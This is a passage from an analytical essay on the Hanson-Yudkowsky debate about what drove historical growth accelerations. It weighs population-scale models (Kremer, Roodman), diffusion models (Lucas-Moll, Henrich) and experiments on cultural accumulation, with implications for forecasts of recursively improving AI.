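Hanson counted perhaps two of these as improvements to natural selection and none as a new dominant process. Human culture was far less noticeable in the fossil record. He acknowledged that the fossils are too poor to expect a close match and concluded only that they do not strongly support the ranking.

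Even that modest conclusion relies too heavily on the fossils. The list records when new forms of life became visible but contains no growth rates. It also begins with cells, which already evolved by natural selection, so it cannot show what changed when natural selection began.

Farming and industry are a better test. The ranking seems to imply that the growth rate rose by far the most when humans arrived. In Hanson's figures, it rose about twice as much with farming, and nothing in the ranking obviously explains that. Writing can't explain it, because few early farmers could write and what they wrote did little to improve their crops. For industry, the ranking suggests that the scientific way of thinking was the cause, but Hanson preferred networks of specialists as the explanation. Unfortunately, the figure that matters most to Yudkowsky's theory is Hanson's weakest, the one for humans,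 which mixes brain size with population.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not even thought of farming when he considered major innovations, so Hanson was reading too much into the ranking. He described farming as an ordinary invention that multiplied the number of people who could think, though poor diets may have made them think slightly worse. In his account, food surpluses then led to governments, cities and specialists, and people in cities invented writing. He therefore agreed with Hanson that writing did not cause farming.

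In a later post he denied that an innovation's effect depends only on its rank. He argued that improvements to a search process are rare, so most of history consists of single inventions, some of them huge. By his account, the process of evolution hardly changed between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, although brains grew more sophisticated. Hanson agreed that meta-innovations may well be larger on average and that other features of an innovation matter too.

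But this answer weakens the case for using past accelerations to predict future ones. Hanson had already asked why anyone should expect a change in the search process to speed up growth next time if such changes did not cause the earlier accelerations. By then Yudkowsky was arguing that ordinary inventions had produced impressive progress without recursion, so progress with recursion should be much faster. His thesis relies on the argument about reinvestment and gets little support from the timing of past accelerations.

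### The better wolf

Yudkowsky's more fundamental reply was that Hanson had measured the wrong thing. A new kind of wolf might be 20 percent better at hunting but use 10 percent more energy each day. It would outcompete the old wolves and replace them. If the prey could support only the same total catch, natural selection would have produced a better design while reducing the population from 100 wolves to about 91.

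He thinks human history contains similar cases. A better weapon helps its owners against their rivals but doesn't produce more food. In some industries competition is so strong that customers get the whole benefit of a cheaper process, and the firms that paid for it earn no more than before.

Yudkowsky also did not think that biologists had an agreed measure of progress to replace population. The evolutionary biologist George Williams had asked whether a frog is more advanced than a mammal because its genes must describe a tadpole as well as an adult. A liver fluke, which takes several different forms in water, snails and sheep, has a more complex life cycle than either. Yudkowsky could not even say whether the invention of sex should have led to more new species or fewer.

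The wolf example shows that a design can improve without the population growing. But the example applies best when rivals compete for a fixed supply of food, and farming greatly increased the supply. More importantly, the accelerations to be explained are in population and output. If the amount of design work has no reliable connection with either, a theory of design work can't explain the accelerations, however well it describes the history of life.

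Yudkowsky suggested measuring natural selection by how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. In 2013 he also proposed graphing how much complex order appears on Earth per unit of time. He expects the graph to show two discontinuities, one when life began and one when humans began to design things. As evidence for the second, he calculates that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in an hour or a day.

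The 768 generations are the time a mutation takes to spread after it has appeared. The figure matches a standard approximation, 2 × ln(N) / s, where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the advantage. That formula doesn't include the time natural selection takes to find the mutation. Yudkowsky is therefore comparing the time needed to share a genetic innovation with the time needed to invent a technical one. His preferred measure for natural selection, the replacement of old adaptations by new ones, also depends on how fast the new ones spread. Hanson could use the same number to argue that genes are a very slow way to share innovations.

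Search and spread are hard to separate in natural selection. Many mutations can spread at the same time, so how long one takes to spread does not give the total rate of design. The programmer probably belongs to a much faster process than natural selection, but the comparison does not show whether that process is faster because of the brain or because the programmer starts with languages and tools that thousands of other people made.

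The ranking is also so flexible that it is hard to test. Yudkowsky wrote that whether cells count as an improvement to natural selection is a matter of taste. He then considered counting DNA as one because it opened up so many new designs, and joked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". If an innovation can be ranked higher because its effects were large, then high-ranked innovations have large effects by definition. So the reply protects the theory from Hanson's test but leaves it with little support from the growth record.

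### Measured trends and underlying causes

Yudkowsky bases his case for reasoning about design work anyway on an episode in economics. For years, unemployment in the United States had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, firms and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship broke down. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that forecasting the effects of a new policy requires a model of the causes behind a trend, because the trend may not continue under that policy.

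Yudkowsky argues that past growth came from human brains that stayed roughly the same, so he would not expect past growth rates to hold once the minds doing the work can improve. In 2008 he had complained that Hanson's forecast was the same whatever the next great innovation was. If the innovation were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. If it were an AI that could rewrite itself, he thought Hanson's doubling time of about a month was much too long.

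Hanson answered that new abstractions are very easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to a distant future. He also doubted that full control over its own design would alone give an AI the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But he thinks relying on past trends is no safer, because people disagree about which past events to use for comparison. Hanson chose farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and they reached different forecasts.

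The 2013 paper proposes a way to settle the matter. Each side would state how much it thinks one improvement in thinking contributes to the next, then check whether those assumptions reproduce the history of human evolution, computer chess and chip manufacture. Some of these records differ. Chess programs, for example, need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, while human evolution shows no comparable slowdown. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that returns depend on what people or natural selection invest in, and that no single historical curve represents them all.

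## The case that growing numbers of people explain the record

On the scale view, a larger population produces more ideas, which allow the land to feed more people. Growth could therefore accelerate for thousands of years without a new way of sharing innovations or a new kind of mind. In the best-known version, *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived accelerating growth from two assumptions and compared the result with a million years of population estimates.

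### Two assumptions

Kremer's first assumption concerns invention. A loaf of bread feeds one family, but any number of families can use the same recipe, and inventing it costs the same however many do. If everyone has an equal chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. The level of technology, *A*, then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, *P*:

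growth rate of A = g·P

The number *g* stands for how inventive each person is.

The other assumption goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population rises to whatever the food supply can support. Land is limited, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and a given technology can support only so many people. Kremer suggests, as a generous estimate, that land accounts for about a third of production, so a 1 percent improvement in technology would eventually support about 3 percent more people. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries from AD 1 to 1500 and found support for Malthus. Better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but not to noticeably higher incomes.

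Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology, which gives:

growth rate of P = 3g·P

If every idea reaches everyone at once, and each million people add one percentage point per century to population growth, then the growth rate is proportional to the population and growth is hyperbolic.

| Population | Growth rate per century | Time until it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 5,000 years |
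| 2 million | 2% | 2,500 years |
| 4 million | 4% | 1,250 years |
| 8 million | 8% | 625 years |

Each doubling takes half as long as the last. After 10,000 years the population would be infinite, even though nobody in the example gets better at inventing or sharing.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a forecast that Kremer presumes they made as a joke. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper.

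Kremer explains the slowdown by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. More output then no longer leads to more people, which removes the cause of the acceleration. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, adds in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that new ideas probably become harder to find. Exponential growth in output then requires exponential growth in population, so he finds it unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880.

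### What the fitted curves get right and wrong

In Kremer's data, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passes close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. Other published population estimates gave broadly similar results.

But the recent points, where both numbers are large, strongly influence such a line, and it can miss the early ones by a wide margin. Kremer's table puts world population at 14 million in 3000 BC. The line implies growth of about 0.007 percent a year at that population, while the table gives 0.066 percent, roughly nine times as fast. Kremer found signs of a break around 200 BC and wondered whether the settlement of new land had added to earlier growth.

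He could also find a break in 1800 if he left out the years after 1960. He thinks people may have become more productive at research around then, or a group of related inventions may have arrived together. Either explanation would add to the scale view. Better sharing or better minds might explain a rise in *g*, the inventiveness of each person.

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, simulated history from 25,000 BC using a model in which technology and family size affect each other. The simulation produces thousands of years in which living standards hardly change, followed by a dramatic rise. The feedback between population and ideas explains much of this pattern, but Jones found that arguably the most important factor in the move to modern growth was a larger share of output going to inventors, which increased the reward for invention.

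Roodman fitted output instead of population, added random shocks, and let the data determine how strongly size affects growth. Without the shocks and a small allowance for depreciation, his equation is:

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B

Here *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, and if *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. For the period since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before.

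If *B* is above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date, and Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he takes it as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could rise sharply or collapse.

Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range his model predicts, but the exceptions cluster in time. Output moved steadily higher within the predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has moved steadily lower within it since 1960.

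The model also does badly on the distant past. When Roodman included data from a million years ago, humanity's chance of ever taking off was only about 2 percent in the fitted version. He suspects that language changed the process 40,000 to 50,000 years ago by letting people share ideas more quickly and flexibly than any earlier animal could, so he prefers to start in 10,000 BC. The scale view's most careful statistical model therefore works best when it begins after what may have been a huge improvement in sharing.

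### Whether the separate eras are real

Kremer and Roodman describe one long acceleration, while Hanson describes separate eras of steady growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data are too poor to decide between them. He found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the data at least as well. He also thinks Kremer's model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before industrialization.

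An error in one early figure can make an acceleration appear or vanish. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50 percent higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which would mean growth slowed. Roodman uses an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75 percent for that date.

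The evidence for Hanson's foraging era is weaker still. He took his middle figure, half a million people, from a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the population density in that paper by the inhabited area and got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error. If the error is in the total, there were more people three quarters of a million years ago than when farming began, and the figures no longer show a steady doubling. Hanson's starting figure relies on genetic evidence that covers only the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been a small part of the population at the time.

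The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 might be worthless for this purpose. But he thought discarding them would weaken both sides' cases, since they also supply some of the main evidence against smooth acceleration. The best data begin around 1500 and show growth speeding up over several centuries, which three exponential curves fit badly. A model with separate eras also needs more adjustable numbers than one with smooth acceleration. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look like gradual acceleration while it was happening. Hanson's more flexible formula, in which farming gives way slowly to industry, produces this pattern.

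Roodman's reply to Garfinkel was mainly about how to test models of this kind. Any curve fits any history if the modeller can attribute every gap between them to chance. To test a curve properly, the modeller has to state in advance how chance works, then check whether the gaps are random. If the data stay above the curve for a century and below it for the next, the curve probably has the wrong shape. Roodman also thought Garfinkel had mostly tested too narrow a claim, that growth rises in exact proportion to size. Growth accelerates without limit for any *B* above zero, so evidence against a value of 1 does not rule out most of the hypothesis.

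Roodman's own model does only moderately well by this standard, given the runs of high and low values since 1820. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it implied about a one in ten chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. But events with a one in ten chance happen too often for this result to establish a separate industrial era, and Hanson's growth paper doesn't test its own curves in an equivalent way. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky allows that perfect records might show smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct eras in others, and the present data can't rule that out either.

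### What is left for better sharing to explain

If growth accelerated smoothly, there were no separate jumps, and Hanson's search for a special cause behind each one is misguided. Sharing would still have improved as people lived closer together and built roads and ships, but as one part of a gradual process.

If the eras are real, the scale view has trouble explaining them. In Hanson's figures, the farming population doubled at least seven times, growing more than a hundredfold at a steady rate. Under Kremer's equation, the growth rate should also have risen more than a hundredfold, or about 14-fold with Roodman's value of *B*. Something must have kept the growth rate steady during the farming era and then raised it at the end.

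A steady growth rate is itself hard to explain. Roodman shows that if technology, population and capital all depend on output, a constant growth rate almost never occurs unless the modeller assumes it. To keep growth steady, the two opposing tendencies that Hanson relies on would have to cancel almost exactly for thousands of years, even as the number of potential inventors multiplied.

If there was a single industrial transition, as Garfinkel suggests, then the data clearly show only one acceleration, and it is the one for which Hanson is least confident in his sharing explanation.

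However, the scale and sharing views can both be right, because a large population only helps if ideas reach the people who could use them. If the million people in the earlier example were split evenly among 100 valleys with no contact, each valley would have the ideas of only 10,000 people, and its population would grow by 0.01 percent per century instead of 1 percent. Opening paths between the valleys would raise the growth rate a hundredfold without adding any people. The *P* in Kremer's equation is effectively the number of people whose ideas reach one another, which can rise through births or better contact. Population growth could then account for a long, gradual acceleration, and improvements in contact for any sudden ones.

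Kremer's best evidence fits this combined view. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations advance technology faster, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their land areas. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24. Population density was 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia.

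The size of the gaps fits less well. When Kremer set his model to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual density. Larger regions also contain more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have helped them whatever their population. And because larger regions had more people and also more people within reach of one another, the comparison can't separate the effect of population from the effect of contact. The comparison does count against the idea that technology improves at its own pace regardless of population or contact.

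### Why the largest populations did not industrialise first

In 1750 China had about 225 million people and India 175 million, compared with 140 million in Europe. If a large population were enough to start industrialization, it should probably have begun in Asia.

Kremer replies that his equation applies to all the people among whom technology can spread, however slowly, and does not imply that populous countries grow faster. In his example, Belgium is richer than Zaire because its people and institutions are better able to use technology that others invented. This explains why a small country can be rich today, but it is less helpful in explaining the start of industry, when most of the technology did not yet exist anywhere.

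Kremer lets inventiveness vary between countries. People in a poor, crowded country may produce fewer inventions each, and if inventiveness depends strongly enough on income, a larger population could lower the total. He estimates that this would happen only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. He also says that political and economic institutions can matter more than population when comparing countries, or over short periods, and that their effects may average out over very long ones. The scale view can therefore accommodate poor, crowded countries such as China and India, but scale alone doesn't explain where industry began.

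How much more inventive Europeans had to be than the Chinese depends on whose ideas one counts. If Europe and China had no contact, Europeans needed to be only about 1.6 times as inventive per person to match China's total. Great Britain, where industry began, had fewer than 10 million people in 1750. If the British had worked alone, they would have had to be more than twenty times as inventive per person as the Chinese, which is hard to believe. The gap is much easier to explain if British inventors could draw on ideas from most of Europe.

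## Can sharing alone raise a growth rate? What the models show

Hanson's account of history requires that better spread of innovations could, by itself, make an economy grow faster and keep growing faster, even if people were no more inventive than before. History is a poor test of this because sharing and invention usually improved together. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one and hold the other fixed. Anthropologists and economists have built several such models for other purposes, and the results depend mostly on where new ideas come from in each model.

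### Copying the best person in a group

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain how the isolated people of Tasmania could have lost useful tools. In the model, *N* people learn a skill, such as making nets, and each tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few do better through a lucky mistake or an experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

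Two numbers describe the learners' results. The most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by an amount *a*, the loss in copying. The results also vary from one learner to another, and *b* measures how widely. Henrich assumes that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by:

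change in skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*. The constant 0.577 is there because the average of a Gumbel curve lies slightly above its peak.

The average learner therefore falls short of the teacher by *a* − 0.577*b*. The best learner exceeds the average one by about *b*·ln *N*, which grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional result. Skill rises if the best learner exceeds the average learner by more than the average learner falls short of the teacher.

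Suppose *b* is 1, *a* is 7 and there are 1,000 learners, which is roughly Henrich's estimate for a Tasmanian craft practised by one sex. The average learner falls short of the teacher by 6.42, the best learner is 6.91 above the average one, and skill rises by about 0.48 per generation. Each learner has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the teacher, so all the progress comes from about one person in each generation.

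| Case | *a* | *b* | *N* | Gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| Copying loss a fifth lower | 5.6 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.88 |
| Twice as many learners | 7 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.18 |
| Results a fifth more varied | 7 | 1.2 | 1,000 | 1.98 |

Cutting the copying loss by a fifth almost quadruples the rate of progress. A group would need about 4,050 learners to get the same gain from numbers alone. So better copying can greatly speed up progress without more people or experiments, as the sharing view requires. But making the results a fifth more varied helps slightly more, and this variation is the model's only source of new techniques. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer better copying to more experimenting as an explanation.

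### The threshold

Skill stays constant when the two sides of the formula balance, which happens at a population of:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

With *b* at 1, this threshold is about 616 people if *a* is 7 and about 152 if *a* is 5.6. A group of 500 would therefore slowly lose skill if the copying loss, *a*, is 7 and gain skill if it is 5.6. Complex skills are harder to copy, so they have a larger *a* relative to *b* and need more learners. A shrinking group can therefore lose its most complex techniques while still improving its simple ones.

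Close to the threshold, small changes have large effects. If *a* is 7.477 in a group of 1,000, skill rises by only 0.008 per generation. Cutting *a* by about 6 percent, to 7, multiplies that gain by 60, the same factor as Hanson's acceleration for industry. This makes it more plausible that a modest improvement in copying set off a great acceleration. But raising *b* by 6 percent would have the same effect, so we can't infer the cause from a 60-fold jump alone.

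The formula also holds *a* fixed as skill rises, which is unlikely to be true for long if complex skills are harder to copy. Suppose instead that the loss is proportional to skill, so that *a* equals *c* times the skill level. Skill then rises until the loss catches up, and settles at b(0.577 + ln N)/c. Cutting *c* by a fifth raises that final level by a quarter, but progress then stops again, so a one-time improvement in copying has only a level effect. People would have to keep improving their copying as their techniques became more complex to get a lasting rise in the growth rate.

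People can also improve sharing by choosing different teachers. Henrich considers a version in which learners copy the most skilled person a fraction *p* of the time and their own parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole formula by *p* and leaves the threshold unchanged. Some field studies attribute 70 to 80 percent of craft skills to parents, while others find an influence of about 5 percent. If a society moved from 80 percent to 5 percent, *p* would rise from 0.2 to 0.95 and skill would improve almost five times as fast, without anyone copying more accurately or experimenting more. But *p* can't exceed 1, so a change of teachers could produce a 60-fold rise only if people had previously learned almost everything from their parents.

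### Copying compared with three kinds of invention

In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) compared copying with invention directly. Cumulative culture is know-how that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Their simulated group starts with two techniques and goes through 5,000 events, each of which is one of four kinds:

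- **Novel invention** adds one of ten basic techniques.
- **Combination** joins two existing techniques to make a new one.
- **Modification** produces a new version of an existing technique.
- **Loss** removes a technique, most often one of the less useful ones.

The rate of loss represents how accurately people copy techniques. This choice relies on earlier work by Magnus Enquist and colleagues, who found that techniques survive exponentially longer as copying becomes more accurate.

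Lewis and Laland ran the simulation with many different values for the four rates and scored each resulting culture for richness and complexity. The loss rate on its own explained 75 percent of the variation in scores. Combination explained 30 percent and modification 10 percent, while novel invention had no significant effect. (The figures come from separate calculations, so they don't add up to 100.) Complex cultures developed only if losses made up at most half of all events, and they became much richer when that share fell from 50 to 40 percent.

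Simple arithmetic would suggest a threshold at one half, since a group that loses techniques more often than it gains them will end up with few. The ranking of the four processes is more informative, but it depends on the set-up. Lewis and Laland class combination and modification as forms of innovation, so their results don't show that creating things is unimportant. They also limited novel invention to ten basic techniques, so it can add nothing once a group has them all, though allowing twenty gave similar results. Nobody in the simulation can invent a complex technique from scratch, a restriction they defend by citing historians who find little evidence that people ever do.

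They also ran simulations in which each rate varied independently, because when the four rates must add up to 1, a lower rate of loss automatically means a higher rate of creation. The strongest effects still involved loss. But this result depends on how widely they varied each rate, and they had no measurements of real copying accuracy to compare with.

Two of their examples show that accurate copying isn't enough by itself to sustain growth. Both have a loss rate of 0.4, and in both, events become more frequent as techniques accumulate. With novel invention at 0.3, combination at 0.1 and modification at 0.2, the number of techniques rose and then levelled off. With those rates at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it grew exponentially. Copying was equally good in both cases, so the mix of novel invention, combination and modification determined whether growth continued.

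*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also reports a copying threshold, from a different simulation in which brains evolve too. If most individuals started out learning from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 percent accurate. If most started out learning alone, copying had to be almost perfect for this to happen, although the simulation was deliberately designed to put social learners at a disadvantage. Better copying favoured larger brains in this model, so it would be hard to tell afterwards which of the two had caused a group's success.

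### Growth through meetings

Economists have found a much stronger effect of sharing. In Kremer's model, as in many others, everyone can use an idea as soon as one person has it, so sharing cannot improve. In *Ideas and Growth*, Lucas (2009) instead assumes that all knowledge is in the heads of particular people.

Lucas and Moll (2014), in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, developed this into a model of a whole economy. People divide their time between producing goods and looking for better ideas. From time to time, someone who is looking meets another person at random and observes how productive they are. If the other person is more productive, the observer adopts their method. Otherwise nothing changes. Nobody in the basic model invents anything, but the economy grows at a steady rate:

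growth rate = θ·m

Here *m* is the average number of such meetings per person per year, and θ (theta) measures how far ahead the most productive people are. At high levels of productivity *z*, the share of people above *z* is proportional to z^(−1/θ). If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling a high *z* divides the share of people above it by four.

The formula follows from what happens near the top of the productivity distribution. Very few people are above any given high level of productivity, so almost everyone who meets one of them is below that level and moves above it by copying. The share of people above it therefore grows at the rate *m*. If θ is 0.5, then by the time that share has doubled, the level that only the top 1 percent exceed has risen by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 41 percent. In general, the top 1 percent's threshold rises at θ times the rate *m*, and the rest of the population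 follows at the same pace. If everyone looks for ideas equally often, the share of people above any fixed level traces the same kind of S-shaped curve that Griliches found for hybrid corn.

Income per person in rich countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since the Second World War. If θ is 0.5, as earnings data suggest, *m* must be 0.04, or one meeting per person every 25 years. A meeting in this sense must therefore be a rare chance to adopt a whole way of working. Doubling *m* would double growth to 4 percent, and a 60-fold increase in *m* would make growth 60 times as fast.

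The model also reproduces Hanson's observation that the first farmers and industrialists were hardly more productive than their predecessors. If people spend more time looking for ideas, they have less time to produce, so output falls at first, but it then grows faster. Lucas and Moll find that people spend too little time looking, because they ignore the benefit to others who will later learn from them.

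Some other versions of their model are less favourable to the sharing view. In one, people can also learn from anyone who approaches them. This makes sharing easier, but growth slows because everyone leaves more of the searching to others.

In another version, people often fail to learn from those far ahead of them. Long-run growth is then proportional to the chance that a person can learn from someone else no matter how far ahead they are. If that chance is one in ten, the economy grows a tenth as fast as one with the same number of meetings where people can always learn from those ahead. This version fits Hanson's argument that improved seed spreads more easily than skills do.

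### When copying runs out

In the basic model, growth is possible without invention only because there is no best idea. However productive people become, someone is already more productive, so there is always a better idea to copy. Lucas and Moll accept that, taken literally, this means all knowledge existed at the start.

If the best existing idea is finite, people eventually catch up with it, and meeting more often only gets them there sooner, which is a level effect. *The Growth Dynamics of Innovation, Diffusion, and the Technology Frontier* (Perla, Tonetti and Benhabib, 2014) says that growth "cannot continue forever" without new ideas if the frontier is finite.

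Lucas and Moll therefore added a source of undiscovered ideas. They found that drawing on this source less often doesn't reduce long-run growth, as long as people sometimes do. Growth still equals the meeting rate multiplied by θ, so it falls to zero without meetings. Lucas and Moll conclude that "diffusion rather than innovation is the engine for growth" in this economy, which is very close to Hanson's claim.

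The result holds only if the quality of ideas in the outside source has no upper limit, and enough of them are extremely good that θ, which now describes this source, stays above zero. A single rare discovery can then be so far ahead of existing practice that people are still catching up with it long afterwards. If the undiscovered ideas are more ordinary, growth dies out however often people meet. This is an odd basis for the sharing view, since Hanson thinks nearly all innovation consists of small improvements.

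A formula by the economist Erzo Luttmer, which Lucas and Moll report, fits small improvements better. In his model, each person's productivity also changes slightly at random, for better or worse. If *u* is the typical size of these changes, then:

growth rate = u·√(2m)

Growth is now zero if either variation or meetings are missing, and it responds more to variation. Doubling *u* doubles the growth rate, while doubling *m* raises it by only 41 percent. To make growth 60 times as fast through sharing alone, people would have to meet 3,600 times as often. If variation also rose 15-fold, they would have to meet only 16 times as often.

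*Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2021) combines the two processes in a model where each firm chooses to innovate, adopt a better technology or keep the one it has. Innovation widens the gap between the best and worst technologies in use, and adoption narrows it. Because adoption is costly, some firms always lag behind.

If the gap between average productivity and the best technology settles at a steady size, the average grows as fast as the best technology, which only innovators can improve. Suppose the best technology improves by 2 percent a year and the average firm is half as productive as the best. If cheaper adoption raises the average to 80 percent of the best over 30 years, output grows by about 3.6 percent a year in that period and then returns to 2 percent. To raise growth permanently, cheaper adoption would also have to make firms innovate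 more. It might do so if innovators can charge others for using their ideas, but it could also lead firms to wait and copy.

This limits how much past growth the spread of existing techniques can explain. The best practices of 1700 were nowhere near a thousand times as productive as the average, so most of the techniques behind the thousandfold growth of industrial output did not yet exist. If better sharing caused that acceleration, it must have done so mainly by helping people invent more techniques.

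### When more contact produces less

Sharing can lead to new inventions by bringing different ideas together. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students in Montpellier, who played a computer game in groups of six. The players tried to develop a remedy for a virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Certain mixtures unlocked better ingredients along one of two paths. To get beyond the third step on either path, a player needed the third ingredient from both.

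In twelve of the groups, every player saw the results of the other five after each of the 72 rounds. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs. For the first 36 rounds, these players saw only their partner's results. After that, they took turns visiting another pair for three rounds.

| Result by the end of the game | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
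| Reached the third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better early on because everyone could adopt a good discovery immediately, and usually did. They then all followed the same path. On average, they had found their best remedy by round 35, before the separate pairs had made any contact. After that, switching to the other path would have meant accepting lower scores for a while, so they didn't switch. All seven of the partly connected groups that found both key ingredients went on to combine them.

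With twelve groups of each kind, the exact percentages are uncertain, but seven successes against none is unlikely to be luck. The more serious limitation is that Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required combining the two paths. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, players searched a map on which they could move between any two points, and better connected groups did better. Copying in Derex and Boyd's game was also effortless. Outside a laboratory, small isolated groups lose techniques more easily, so Derex and Boyd expect some intermediate amount of contact to be best.

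*The origins of human cumulative culture* also reports simulations in which full connection protects against loss but eliminates diversity, while extreme fragmentation causes small groups to lose what they know. In *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, skill rises suddenly when people have an average of about five links each, but the group then practises fewer different skills. This jump in the group's level of skill gives some support to Hanson's idea that a gradual increase in contact can have an abrupt effect.

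The experiment is compatible with Hanson's account of farming, even though he attributes the acceleration to a "fully connected" network. He means that a chain of travel and trade linked every community to every other, while in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups everyone could see everyone else's work all the time. Early farmers were much more like the separate pairs, who had only occasional visitors. But the result is a reason not to assume that faster sharing always means faster growth, and AI agents that copied each other instantly would be more like the groups that got stuck.

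### Whether creation and sharing can be separated

All of these comparisons assume that creating an innovation and spreading it are different processes. The reader who commented on *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation* objected that natural selection does both at once, and that culture does too, because people vary techniques as they copy them and choose which ones to copy. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes evolution in general as a learning process, in which selection creates information by eliminating the options that don't work. If farmers try ten varieties of wheat and end up planting only one, the spread of that variety is how they discovered it was the best.

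Henrich's formula expresses the objection mathematically. In his model, imperfect copying produces both the losses and the lucky improvements. If everyone copied perfectly, *a* and *b* would both be zero and skill would never change. Teaching that halved both would leave the threshold unchanged but cut the gain in the first example from 0.48 to 0.24. More accurate copying speeds up progress only if it reduces the usual losses by more than it reduces the variety of results.

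People also improve techniques on purpose while they learn them. Lewis and Laland discuss this as "intelligent copying", a term from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and concede that it mixes processes their model treats separately. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends as critically on mental flexibility as on accurate copying. If so, an ability that makes someone a better learner will often make them a better inventor too.

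The objection is strongest for natural selection and human culture, the changes Hanson is most confident about, because these involve a new way of copying. It is weaker for farming and industry, where he thinks people gained access to innovations from further away. A trader who carries seed over a mountain pass spreads an innovation without changing it. But if farmers on the other side cross the seed with their own variety, the trader has also helped to create a new variety.

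## What set humans apart: better minds or better copying?

The arrival of humans is the hardest acceleration to explain because brains and culture both changed. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated five to seven million years ago. Since then humans have spread to almost every habitat on land, while chimpanzees still live in African forests and savannahs and use a few simple tools. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to a better mind. Hanson attributes it to copying that was good enough for know-how to accumulate.

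### The argument over chimpanzees

In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as people, though some are smaller. He argues that natural selection had too little time in five million years to build much complex new machinery, so the human advantage must come from small, late changes. Yet chimpanzees take no part in science or the economy. They have some skills that people lack, such as drawing ants out of a nest with a branch, but these don't put them ahead in any scientific field. Yudkowsky concludes that architecture matters more than content, since a species with the right kind of brain can acquire whatever knowledge it lacks.

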